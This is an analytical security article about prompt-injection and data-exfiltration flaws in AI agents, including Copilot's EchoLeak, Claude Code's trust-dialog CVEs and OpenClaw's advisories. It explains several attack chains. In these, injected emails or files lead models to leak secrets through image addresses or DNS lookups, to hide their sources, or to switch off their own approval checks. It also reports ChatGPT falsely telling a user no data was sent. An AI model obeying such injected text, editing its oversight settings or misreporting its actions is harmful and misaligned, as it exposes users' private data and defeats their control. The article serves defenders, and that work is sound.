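Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents record where each memory came from, ask the user to confirm sensitive ones, and log changes. The harness should do this, because a model that has accepted a malicious instruction may also obey the part telling it not to mention the change. Claude Code already shows a short notice, such as "Saved 2 memories", when Claude writes to its memory. A user who had only asked for a summary of some emails might find that odd and investigate. The notice would be less useful for an agent working in the background, and probably of no use against MemoryTrap, in which a script rather than Claude made the changes.

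Recording a note's source is hard because once a model has read a user's request and a stranger's email together, nobody can be sure which of them the note came from. But the harness can detect whether outside content was in the context when the model wrote the note. It could mark such notes as unconfirmed and ask the user about them before relying on them. This would also flag many legitimate notes, including the dates from the hotel confirmation, so the user would face even more questions. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's memory files can record a note's type and when Claude last changed it, but mentions no field for its source.

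Microsoft and Rehberger both advise users to review their assistant's memories periodically and delete anything suspicious. Claude Code stores its memories in plain text files that users can open and edit. The advice was easier to follow for ChatGPT in 2024, when its memory was a list of separate entries. OpenAI says that the newer summary does not include everything ChatGPT may draw on, and that choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove something completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other file or connected app that contains it. Someone who deletes only the false entry may therefore leave behind a conversation or email that ChatGPT could learn it from again.

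## Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak: private data leaving by permitted routes

SpAIware needed both a false memory and a way to send conversations out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's fix blocked the sending. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not involve memory. A single email from a stranger could lead Copilot to send a company's internal data to the stranger's server, even if the recipient never opened the email or clicked on anything. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. The company sold protection for AI products, and its research team is now part of Cato Networks.

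### How one email got data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's material. When someone asks about a project, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds what seems relevant to the model's context. The mailbox contains emails from outside the company, so the search can return those too.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how Aim's researchers wrote an email covering many subjects an employee might ask about, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it. The email's instructions led the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the user's browser automatically requested the image, sending the data with the request.

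Microsoft had anticipated much of this. Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it missed the email because the text seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise every link format. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The policy blocked the attacker's server but permitted Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any web address it received. The browser's request therefore reached the attacker through Teams.

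Aim calls the attack "zero-click", which is accurate in that the user doesn't have to click anything in the email. But as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, notes, the user still has to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. That is not much of an obstacle if the victim uses Copilot every day. The victim was also unlikely to notice the attack, because the email instructed the model not to cite it as a source.

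Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 (critical), while the US government's database lists it as 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's (2025) copy of the CVE record. Microsoft's score covers damage beyond Copilot itself and some alteration of data, while the government's covers only the disclosure. The record lists no known exploitation. Ravia's claim that the attack completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity" is misleading, because integrity refers to the alteration of data, and even Microsoft rated that effect as low.

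### Three conditions that had to hold together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that such thefts become possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak met all three conditions. Copilot could read the user's private data, it added a stranger's text to its context, and it displayed answers in a way that made the browser fetch an outside address.

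The theft fails if any one of these is missing. The stranger's email supplies the malicious instructions, and the private data is what the attacker wants to steal. If the browser had not fetched the image, the model might still have written an image address containing company secrets, but the address would have stayed in the user's chat window.

Willison's third condition also covers slower routes, such as a link that the user has to click. Copilot had a flaw of this kind before EchoLeak, which required no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email that led Copilot to retrieve sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

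None of the three conditions is a fault in itself. Copilot would be of little use if it could not read company files, and people want help with email from outside the company, which is probably why the combination is so common. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and says vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

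To Ravia, the main fault in EchoLeak is that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares the model to a confused deputy in older software, acting for the email's sender. On this view, Microsoft should stop outside email from directing what the model does with internal documents, regardless of how data could leave.

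### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE entry does not describe the change. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft "reportedly" added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts.

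On the public evidence, the repair removed the third condition, but only for the route Aim had found. The new options would remove the first condition for a company that turned them on. Aim's own pages differ on whether an administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of his knowledge, none could, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says customers can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Both statements could be true if the setting arrived with the repair, but neither page gives a date for it.

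Removing the first condition for everyone would have been more thorough. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown outsiders never contributes to answers about internal projects, but their table of defences marks the same measure as failing to stop the automatic leak. They ran no experiments to show which is right. The measure would also exclude some useful mail, so an employee asking why a delivery was late might get an answer that ignored the supplier's emails.

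### Copilot again, in 2026

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak from Copilot in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack used a link to Copilot's search page that contained a request written by the attacker. If a user clicked the link, Copilot carried out the request as though the user had typed it. It searched the user's mailbox and put what it found in an image address. Copilot was supposed to neutralise images in its answers, but it did so only after an answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image.

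Copilot's content security policy blocked the attacker's server, as it had in EchoLeak. This time the request went through Bing, which the policy permitted and whose image search would fetch an address supplied by anyone. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way a year earlier. Varonis advises companies to treat every permitted site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible route for stealing data, which is better than just blocking one Teams service or one Bing feature.

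Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as critical but scores it only 6.5. That score reflects the same assumptions as the government's 7.5 for EchoLeak, except that the victim has to click, so the fall from EchoLeak's 9.3 makes the drop in severity look larger than it is. Microsoft had fully fixed this flaw too and knew of no exploitation.

Ravia's team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more routes on 3 December under the name ReLeak. All three began with an email the victim did not have to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and that a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November.

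Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a "campaign", which suggests criminals at work. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato complains that "too little progress has been made". The company has a commercial reason to say so, but the record supports the complaint. More than a year after EchoLeak, Copilot was still retrieving strangers' emails alongside a company's private data, and Microsoft was still closing routes one at a time.

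### Why products have routes that nobody listed

In EchoLeak, a request to display an image also carried data out of the product. Almost any contact with the outside can carry data out, whatever its purpose, and Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless". A developer asked to list them will probably think of email, uploads and messages to other services, because these exist to send data, rather than image requests, which exist to display pictures.

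Coding agents can leak data by a less visible route, the lookup of a website's address. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name. That request normally reaches a server that the name's owner controls, so the owner receives any data included in the name, even if the computer never contacts the site.

In 2025 Claude Code normally asked the developer before running a command, unless the command was on a list that Anthropic considered safe. Some commands on the list performed domain name lookups. Rehberger, who had found SpAIware, put instructions in a source file and had Claude Code analyse it. The agent read a secret key from the project and sent it out through a domain name lookup without asking for approval. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* recounts that Claude refused his first, more direct requests and would not contact domains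 known for security testing, but accepted an ordinary domain. A vendor that tested only with the well-known domains could therefore have overestimated the model's resistance to such attacks.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June in version 1.0.4. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), gives a severity of 7.1 and attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The commands were safe in that they changed nothing on the developer's computer, but they could still send data from it.

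OpenAI made a similar mistake in ChatGPT. It ran ChatGPT's code in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet, but domain name lookups still worked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows the consequence using a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the lookups carried the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model treated the environment as unable to send data, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. OpenAI said it had already found the problem itself, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

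In a third example, Claude Code could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking for permission. The site publicly counts each file's downloads. According to OSV's *Claude Code* (2026), an attacker who got instructions into the agent's context could make it download files from the attacker's own pages, then read the stolen data from the pattern of downloads. The requests did not have to contain any of the data, so a reviewer checking each one for secrets would have found only ordinary downloads from a reputable site. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

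Some routes also bypass the customer's monitoring. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send inbox data to an attacker. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

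### GrafanaGhost and a disputed "zero-click"

Companies use Grafana, an open-source program, to monitor their systems and business data. On 7 April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Noma Security had found a leak in Grafana's AI assistant and that Grafana Labs had already fixed it. Noma named the leak GrafanaGhost. The attack used hidden instructions to make the assistant display an image from the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. Grafana was supposed to block external images, but the function that checked their addresses wrongly treated some external addresses as internal.

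Noma said the leak happened in the background without any action by the user. Grafana Labs disputes this. Its security chief, Joe McManus, says in a statement published in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in a log, even after the assistant had pointed them out. He also says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

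Each company has an interest in its own version of events, and neither SecurityWeek nor Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* reports an independent test. The companies agree that the image check was faulty and that Grafana Labs fixed it, but they disagree about how easily a stranger's text could take control of the assistant. GrafanaGhost is therefore reasonable evidence that an outbound restriction was defective, but poor evidence that an attacker could have exploited the defect without the user's help.

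### An effect or a family of its own?

Data leaks can have many causes, so leaking data is not enough to put agents in the same family. SpAIware began with a false memory, Invariant Labs' experiments with a poisoned tool description, and ClaudeBleed with a script that posed as the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis* accordingly treats EchoLeak as a combination of injected instructions, privileged access and a way to send data out. If sending data out is merely the last step of every theft, it doesn't explain why the theft was possible.

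The objection is right about leaks in general, but the outbound flaws have their own cause. The product restricts what may leave but permits a route because it serves some other purpose. This definition includes EchoLeak's image request and the name lookups in Claude Code and ChatGPT. It excludes ClaudeBleed's theft by email, because an email tool is meant to send email and the fault lay in accepting the instruction.

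EchoLeak and SearchLeak support treating the route by which data leaves separately from the way the attacker's text arrives. In EchoLeak the text arrived in an email, while in SearchLeak it arrived in a link that Copilot treated as the user's own request. Keeping outside mail away from internal data, as Ravia's argument implies, would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak. Refusing to load images through services that fetch any address would have stopped both.

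As with MCPoison, the official weakness types don't show that these flaws belong to the same family. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak as command injection, CWE-77, but Microsoft's entry now uses the broader CWE-74. The name-lookup flaw has a third type, CWE-78. Only the Hugging Face record includes a type for covert channels, although data left by an unintended route in all these cases.

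The family is still less uniform than overbroad origin trust. Teams and Bing served nearly the same purpose in two attacks on Copilot, and two unrelated companies overlooked name lookups, so those cases clearly belong together. Grafana's case fits less well, because its developers had recognised images as a risk but made a mistake in the address check. Closing the routes would also leave the other two conditions in place. An email that can no longer make Copilot leak a contract might still make it give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier.

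## Claude Code and other coding agents: project files that act before the user trusts them

A coding agent loads files from the project folder as soon as it starts. Developers often download projects written by strangers, so an attacker may have written those files. An attack can therefore begin before the user asks for anything, whereas EchoLeak took effect only when an employee asked Copilot a question. To guard against this, Claude Code and similar tools ask whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic fixed several flaws that let a project's files take effect before the user had answered.

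### What the agent loads from a folder

When a coding agent opens a folder of source code, it looks for files that direct its behavior, whereas a simple text editor only displays the code. Settings can determine which actions need approval and which server the agent contacts. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md go into the model's context. Tool definitions list MCP servers, many of which are programs that the harness starts on the developer's computer. Teams store these files with the code so that everyone has the same setup, and anyone who downloads the project gets them too.

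An instruction file is harmful only if the model follows it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They put malicious rule files into five real software projects, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary coding task, and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 malicious instructions, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

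The harness acts on settings and tool definitions itself, regardless of how the model interprets them. The main safeguard is to ask users whether they trust the project's files, and it works only if the harness waits for the answer before acting on them.

### Two flaws in Claude Code's trust check

Claude Code could run code from a project before the user had accepted the trust dialog, according to Anthropic's advisory of 3 October 2025, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces. The user had to start Claude Code in the malicious folder but did not have to approve anything. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists version 1.0.111 as the fix.

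CVE-2026-21852, published on 21 January 2026, exposed data without running the project's code. Claude Code sends requests to the model through a server, and those requests can include the user's API key. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), a settings file in the project could replace the server's address with an attacker's. Claude Code then sent requests to that address before asking whether the user trusted the project, so the attacker could receive the key. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.65.

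| Step | Intended order | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user starts Claude Code in the folder | The user starts Claude Code in the folder | The user starts Claude Code in the folder |
| 2 | The user answers the trust question | Code from the project runs | Claude Code sends requests, possibly with the API key, to the address in the project's settings |
| 3 | If the answer is yes, the project's files take effect | The user answers the trust question | The user answers the trust question |

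A user who answered "no" was therefore no safer than one who answered "yes". The dialog may have increased the risk, since someone who expects to be asked first has less reason to inspect a folder before opening it.

Researchers at Check Point, the security company that also found MCPoison, found both flaws. Anthropic's advisory credits a user called "avivdon" with finding the first, and HackerNoon's *Claude Code Security Analysis* (2026) credits Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu with finding the second. The assessments attached to the two CVE records list no known exploitation.

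On the newest version of the CVSS severity scale, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives the code-execution flaw 8.7, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives the data leak 5.3. Running an attacker's program on the developer's computer is clearly worse than leaking a key. But the 5.3 is based on a judgement that little confidential data is at stake, which seems to understate the risk when that data may include a working key to the user's account. In the US government's database, Rashidi found a higher score of 7.5 for the leak.

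The two records also have different weakness types, code injection for the first and poorly protected credentials for the second. Neither type covers timing, which is what the flaws have in common.

### The same checkpoint, four times

Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, describes what each repair changed. The October repair made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before starting a project's MCP servers. Some other actions still ran without waiting, so the address setting could still cause a leak in later versions. The January repair stopped projects from changing that address at all.

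At least two more flaws involved the same trust dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes one that let a project run code before the dialog appeared, through plugins for Yarn, a tool that manages JavaScript packages. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.39, well before version 1.0.111, but the public record appeared only in November 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-33068, which Utevsky describes as a project setting that made Claude Code skip the dialog.

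Utevsky leaves out the Yarn flaw and counts three repairs in six months, all for settings that a project should not have been able to control. He argues that Anthropic fixed each reported setting without reviewing the general practice of accepting settings from projects. Adversa, which sells AI security, benefits from this conclusion, but the CVE records are consistent with it. A rule that nothing in the folder takes effect before the user answers would have prevented the October, January and Yarn flaws. The rule would be harder to apply than it sounds, because the Yarn plugins ran through a separate program that loads project files on its own.

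### Premature project trust and an older kind of flaw

Premature project trust means that files in a project folder take effect before the user has decided to trust the folder, or after that trust should have lapsed. The Claude Code flaws are of the first kind, while MCPoison is of the second, because Cursor still treated a command as approved after someone had changed it.

Programmers have long called a similar problem "time of check to time of use". A program correctly determines that a file is safe, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it, so the check no longer applies.

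Rashidi places the Claude Code flaws in this class, saying that the action could happen before the trust dialog's check was complete. MCPoison, the Cursor flaw, is a closer match because the command changed between approval and execution. In the Claude Code flaws, the harness acted before the user answered. Claude Code therefore had to wait for an answer, while Cursor had to ask again when the command changed. A harness that always waits could still run a harmful command that arrives in a later update to a trusted project.

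Rashidi also summarises research on agents that check a file or web page and then act on outdated information about it. In one study, combining three defences reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%. Folder trust should be easier to get right, because the harness controls the trust question and the files it loads, and does not rely on the model to notice a change.

### GitHub Copilot and a setting the agent could change

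An attacker can also get the agent to make a project file dangerous after the user has opened the folder. CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot, which is included in Microsoft's Visual Studio programming software. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, explain that an attacker could hide instructions in a code comment or a bug report that the developer asked Copilot to analyse. The instructions led Copilot to edit a settings file in the project so that its later actions, including running the attacker's commands, no longer needed approval.

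The attack began with prompt injection. Models are expected to follow a stranger's instructions sometimes, and the approval step exists partly to contain that risk. But this agent could remove the approval step because it had permission to write to its own configuration. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly. Rashidi, who checked the flaw against the government's database, gives its severity as 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the fixed release.

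This is a less obvious kind of premature project trust. The developer may have had good reason to trust the folder when opening it, but the dangerous setting appeared later, without any decision by the developer. Even a careful prompt about the folder at the start would not have helped. Adversa has since reported another attack, SymJack, in which harmful settings also appear only after the user has accepted the folder.

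Liu and colleagues describe the same change to Copilot's settings under a different number, CVE-2025-62222. This may be a separate report of a similar flaw, or one of the two papers may have the wrong number. They also list flaws involving project settings in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Zed, and say that many of the attacks they collected begin before the developer sees a warning. They warn more broadly that opening a stranger's project can give an attacker control of the machine without the developer typing anything. That description fits CVE-2025-59536 better than the Copilot flaw, which required the developer to have Copilot read the attacker's text.

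### TrustFall and the meaning of "yes"

All the repairs so far let a project's files take effect once the user has agreed. Adversa's TrustFall report, published on 7 May 2026, questions what that agreement covers. Utevsky tested four command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Each could start programs that the project defined as MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the folder. All four preselected "yes", so pressing Enter once was enough. In Claude Code, which Utevsky examined most closely, the programs ran with the user's permissions and without a sandbox, so they could read files far beyond the project.

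The four tools show different prompts, though an Adversa spokesman's statement to SecurityWeek that they all "behave the same way" is true of what happens after the user accepts. Gemini CLI warns about the project's MCP servers and lists them by name. Cursor CLI warns about them without listing them, while the prompts in Claude Code and Copilot CLI cover only trust in the folder. Claude Code's dialog was more informative before version 2.1. It warned that the project's tool definitions could run code, and it let the user trust the folder while leaving the MCP servers off. The newer dialog prompts the user to confirm that they created or trust the project, with a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

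Anthropic declined the report because it regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so a user who accepts the folder also accepts its configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because the code ran before the user agreed, and a program that starts afterwards is working as designed. Microsoft gave a similar reason for declining the EMBRACE report on VS Code.

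This position has a lot of merit, because developers have always run other people's code when they build or test a project, and a trust decision would mean little if the product kept asking about everything it covered. But it depends on the user being able to judge the folder before opening it. Someone may open an unfamiliar project in Claude Code to find out what it does, and has to accept the folder before getting an answer. The word "here" is also inaccurate for a program that can read the user's files in other folders.

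Utevsky objects that the user's consent is uninformed, though he does not dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary where it has. He points out that Claude Code displays a red warning, with "no" preselected, when a project tries to switch off permission checks for Claude's own tools. It shows no such warning before starting an unknown program, even though the program can run without Claude deciding to do anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product, and that the warning is an additional layer of defence for one of them.

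Whether TrustFall counts as premature project trust depends on this argument. It doesn't count if pressing Enter is a decision to run everything the project defines, but it does if the user decided only that the source code looked trustworthy, because the programs then started before the user had decided to run them. TrustFall is best treated as a borderline case. It has no CVE number, and Adversa did not report it to Google, Cursor or GitHub before publication. Utevsky tested those companies' tools only after Anthropic had replied, and argues that one can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor but not a convention. Adversa's report therefore includes a response only from Anthropic.

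Anthropic's argument is weakest when Claude Code runs with no user present, as it does on servers that companies use to test proposed changes to their software automatically. According to Utevsky, the trust dialog never appears in that mode, so a stranger's proposed change can include programs that run without a prompt. Whoever set up the server agreed to run Claude Code, but hardly consented to each later change. Utevsky advises companies to run the agent only on code that someone has already reviewed, and to keep passwords and signing keys off those servers. Administrators can also impose settings that a project's files cannot override.

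Utevsky wants Claude Code to show a separate prompt for MCP servers, with "no" preselected, and to require approval for each new server. He also wants it to ignore approvals that come from inside the project. Teams could still share their tool definitions, but each developer would have to approve them once. Listing servers by name, as Gemini CLI does, helps only partly, because a malicious server can have an ordinary name. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* traces the problem to a convention that these assistants inherited from older developer tools, which helps explain why four competing products have it.

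### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin

A week after the TrustFall report, the hacking competition Pwn2Own gave coding agents their own category for the first time. The Zero Day Initiative, a part of the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of unknown flaws, runs the competition. The competition's rules are useful because neither the finder nor the vendor decided what counted.

The rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) required contestants to attack the coding agent through something they controlled, such as a web page, a repository (a shared project folder) or a media file. The attack had to arise in a common use of the agent. As at the later contest in Ireland, it also had to cross a security boundary, so jailbreaks did not count. Misleading displays did not count either, unless they concerned permission prompts. The organisers evidently thought a deceptive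 permission prompt could be a real flaw, though a vague prompt like the one in TrustFall is not necessarily deceptive.

The contest ran from 14 to 16 May. Contestants made eleven attempts on coding agents, and ten worked. The totals below come from the daily results in Childs (2026), *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. A "collision" is an attack that worked but used a flaw that someone had already reported.

| Product | Attempts | New flaws | Collisions | Failures | Prize money |
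|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |

Anthropic's products have zeros even though every attack on them succeeded on stage. On the first day, a contestant from Viettel Cyber Security broke into Claude Code with a flaw that Anthropic already knew about but had evidently not fixed in the version on stage. On the last day, Childs reports, one team's flaw overlapped with an earlier attempt at the contest, so a different order in the draw could have changed the result. Because the teams chose which products to attack, Cursor's two losses in two attempts don't show that it is the least secure.

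Contest results are better evidence that an attack works than a vendor's or finder's account, because someone has to perform the attack in front of the organisers within a time limit. They are much less informative about causes. Vendors had 90 days to release fixes before the organiser published the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. The daily results give a cause for only two of the five new flaws. One Codex flaw was a failure to neutralise control characters in text, and another involved what Childs calls "an external control". Childs names no cause for either attack on Cursor. These results don't show how many of the flaws were cases of trusting a project too early.

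Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who took part in some of the private disclosures and saw details of flaws that were still secret, reports that the bugs teams found in Codex resembled one another, as did those in Claude Code. The problems in all three coding tools seemed to have similar sources. One was that the agents rely on ordinary developer tools, whose powerful features become liabilities when an agent uses them. Another was "misguided trust" when agents ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. This is close to Utevsky's complaint about the trust dialog, but the article does not identify the specific flaws, so it supports his argument only in general terms.

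The organisers brought the category back, with the same qualifying rule, for the Irish contest in October. Childs says Berlin had drawn so many registrations that the organisers capped entries at 80. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that contestants again won money for attacks on coding tools. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports 98 previously unknown flaws, including those in phones, printers and other devices.

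## OpenClaw: what 470 security advisories show when counted

Contest results and individual disclosures show that certain flaws exist, but not how common each kind is. OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent from the MemGhost experiments, is one of the few agent products with enough public advisories to count. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories that appeared between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

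OpenClaw came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January 2026. Owners run it on their own computers and talk to it through messaging services such as Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files and control a browser. Owners can add skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, from a public registry called ClawHub. OpenClaw became popular within weeks, and security researchers took an interest before the project had a mature process for handling their reports. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February. Another 150 appeared by the end of the month, and 247 more by mid-April.

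### Where the flaws lay

Suwansathit and colleagues describe flaws by the part of OpenClaw that contains them and by the stage of an attack at which someone could use them. The stages are getting malicious content in, manipulating the model's context, executing actions, obtaining credentials, gaining more privileges, and doing the final damage. Five of these come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the researchers added context manipulation. They counted advisories only by part of OpenClaw. They also marked the stages at which each part could be useful to an attacker, but did not assign individual advisories to stages.

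| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February snapshot | 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Message channels | Receive messages from Telegram, Slack and other services | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
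| Container | Confines the agent's tools in a sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | Add outside code and instructions | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Model context | Holds everything the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Others | Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and the message channels account for 165 of the 280 advisories added after the February snapshot, and they make up just over half of the April total. Command policy had the most advisories in February but was third by April, even though its count grew by 31. Because the ranking changed this much in under two months, it is a poor guide to which part of OpenClaw is least secure.

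The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with seven critical advisories and 47 of high severity. Suwansathit and colleagues show how three flaws around it, none critical alone, together allowed a complete takeover. A tool call could make OpenClaw connect to an outside address and send its access token there. Anyone with the token could then change the list of approved commands and run their own commands on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's developers fixed each of the three flaws separately, partly by restricting the addresses that a tool call can use. No single check had covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command.

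### What the totals depend on

An advisory records a flaw that somebody looked for, found and reported in a form the project accepted. Since the first batch came from an audit, the early figures partly reflect where the auditors chose to look. According to an early version of its security policy, OpenClaw had no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports, which probably favoured finders with other reasons to publish, such as academics and security companies.

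The totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. A mistake repeated in the code for ten messaging services can produce ten advisories, while an equally serious mistake in the gateway produces one. *ASTELD* (2026), a separate analysis of OpenClaw, found that public trackers listed a little over 100 advisories within five months of the project becoming popular, while security vendors reported larger totals using different counting rules.

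Some serious risks never become advisories. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of which outsiders could take over through known flaws. OpenClaw's policy excludes reports about exposure to the internet and warns owners that its web interface is only for local use. The advisory count doesn't include cases where owners ignore that warning or never install the fixes. As with other open-source projects, a long public list doesn't mean OpenClaw is less safe than a hosted assistant.

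### Why so few advisories concern the model's context

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the model's context, which is surprising because Suwansathit and colleagues call context manipulation "the defining characteristic of AI agent kill chains" (the sequences of stages in attacks). They reason that an attacker who controls the model's context does not need to break any permission check, because the model makes the harmful tool call itself and the harness treats it like any other call.

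Much of the gap comes from OpenClaw's rules on what to report. Its security policy has listed exclusions since 30 January 2026, the day before the study's first advisory, and an early version of the list included "Prompt injection attacks". OpenClaw later narrowed this exclusion to attacks that use only prompt injection and do not bypass any permission rule, login check or sandbox.

Anthropic, Google and the Pwn2Own organisers make a similar distinction, and OpenClaw's maintainers have no complete fix for prompt injection. But a personal agent can do a lot of harm without crossing a security boundary. If its owner lets it send email, an injected instruction can make it forward a contract using only a permission it already has.

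The policy also treats installed plugins as trusted, which excludes another kind of attack on the model's context. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill on ClawHub that posed as a tool for looking up stock prices. Its instructions led the agent to tell users they first had to install another program, which was malicious. The researchers cite an entry in OpenClaw's public issue list for this attack, not an advisory.

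Sorting advisories by location hides more cases that involve the model's context. One flaw let text from Slack reach the model unchecked, which made indirect prompt injection possible, but it is counted as a channel flaw. The gateway takeover begins with a tool call, so an attacker would first have to get the model to make that call. According to the researchers' account of the stages, an attacker could use five parts of OpenClaw to manipulate the model's context. Those parts have 161 advisories, about a third of the total. Many of the 161 have little to do with the model, since they concern who may send it messages, but 2.3% is still too low as a measure of how often the context matters.

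The advisories that do fall into the context category mostly describe a mistake in the harness. In four of them, OpenClaw put outside text, such as channel descriptions and log headers, into the context without accounting for instructions it might contain. In another, a message from one agent session appeared in a second session as if the user had typed it. The developers fixed this by recording where each message came from and adding a short note for the model when the source was another session. This was possible because the harness already had the information and had failed to pass it on. There is no similarly easy fix for a malicious sentence in an email that the user asked the agent to read.

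Tests such as the MemGhost experiments are a better way to measure that risk. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) presents a benchmark that delivers malicious instructions to agents such as OpenClaw through email, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats.

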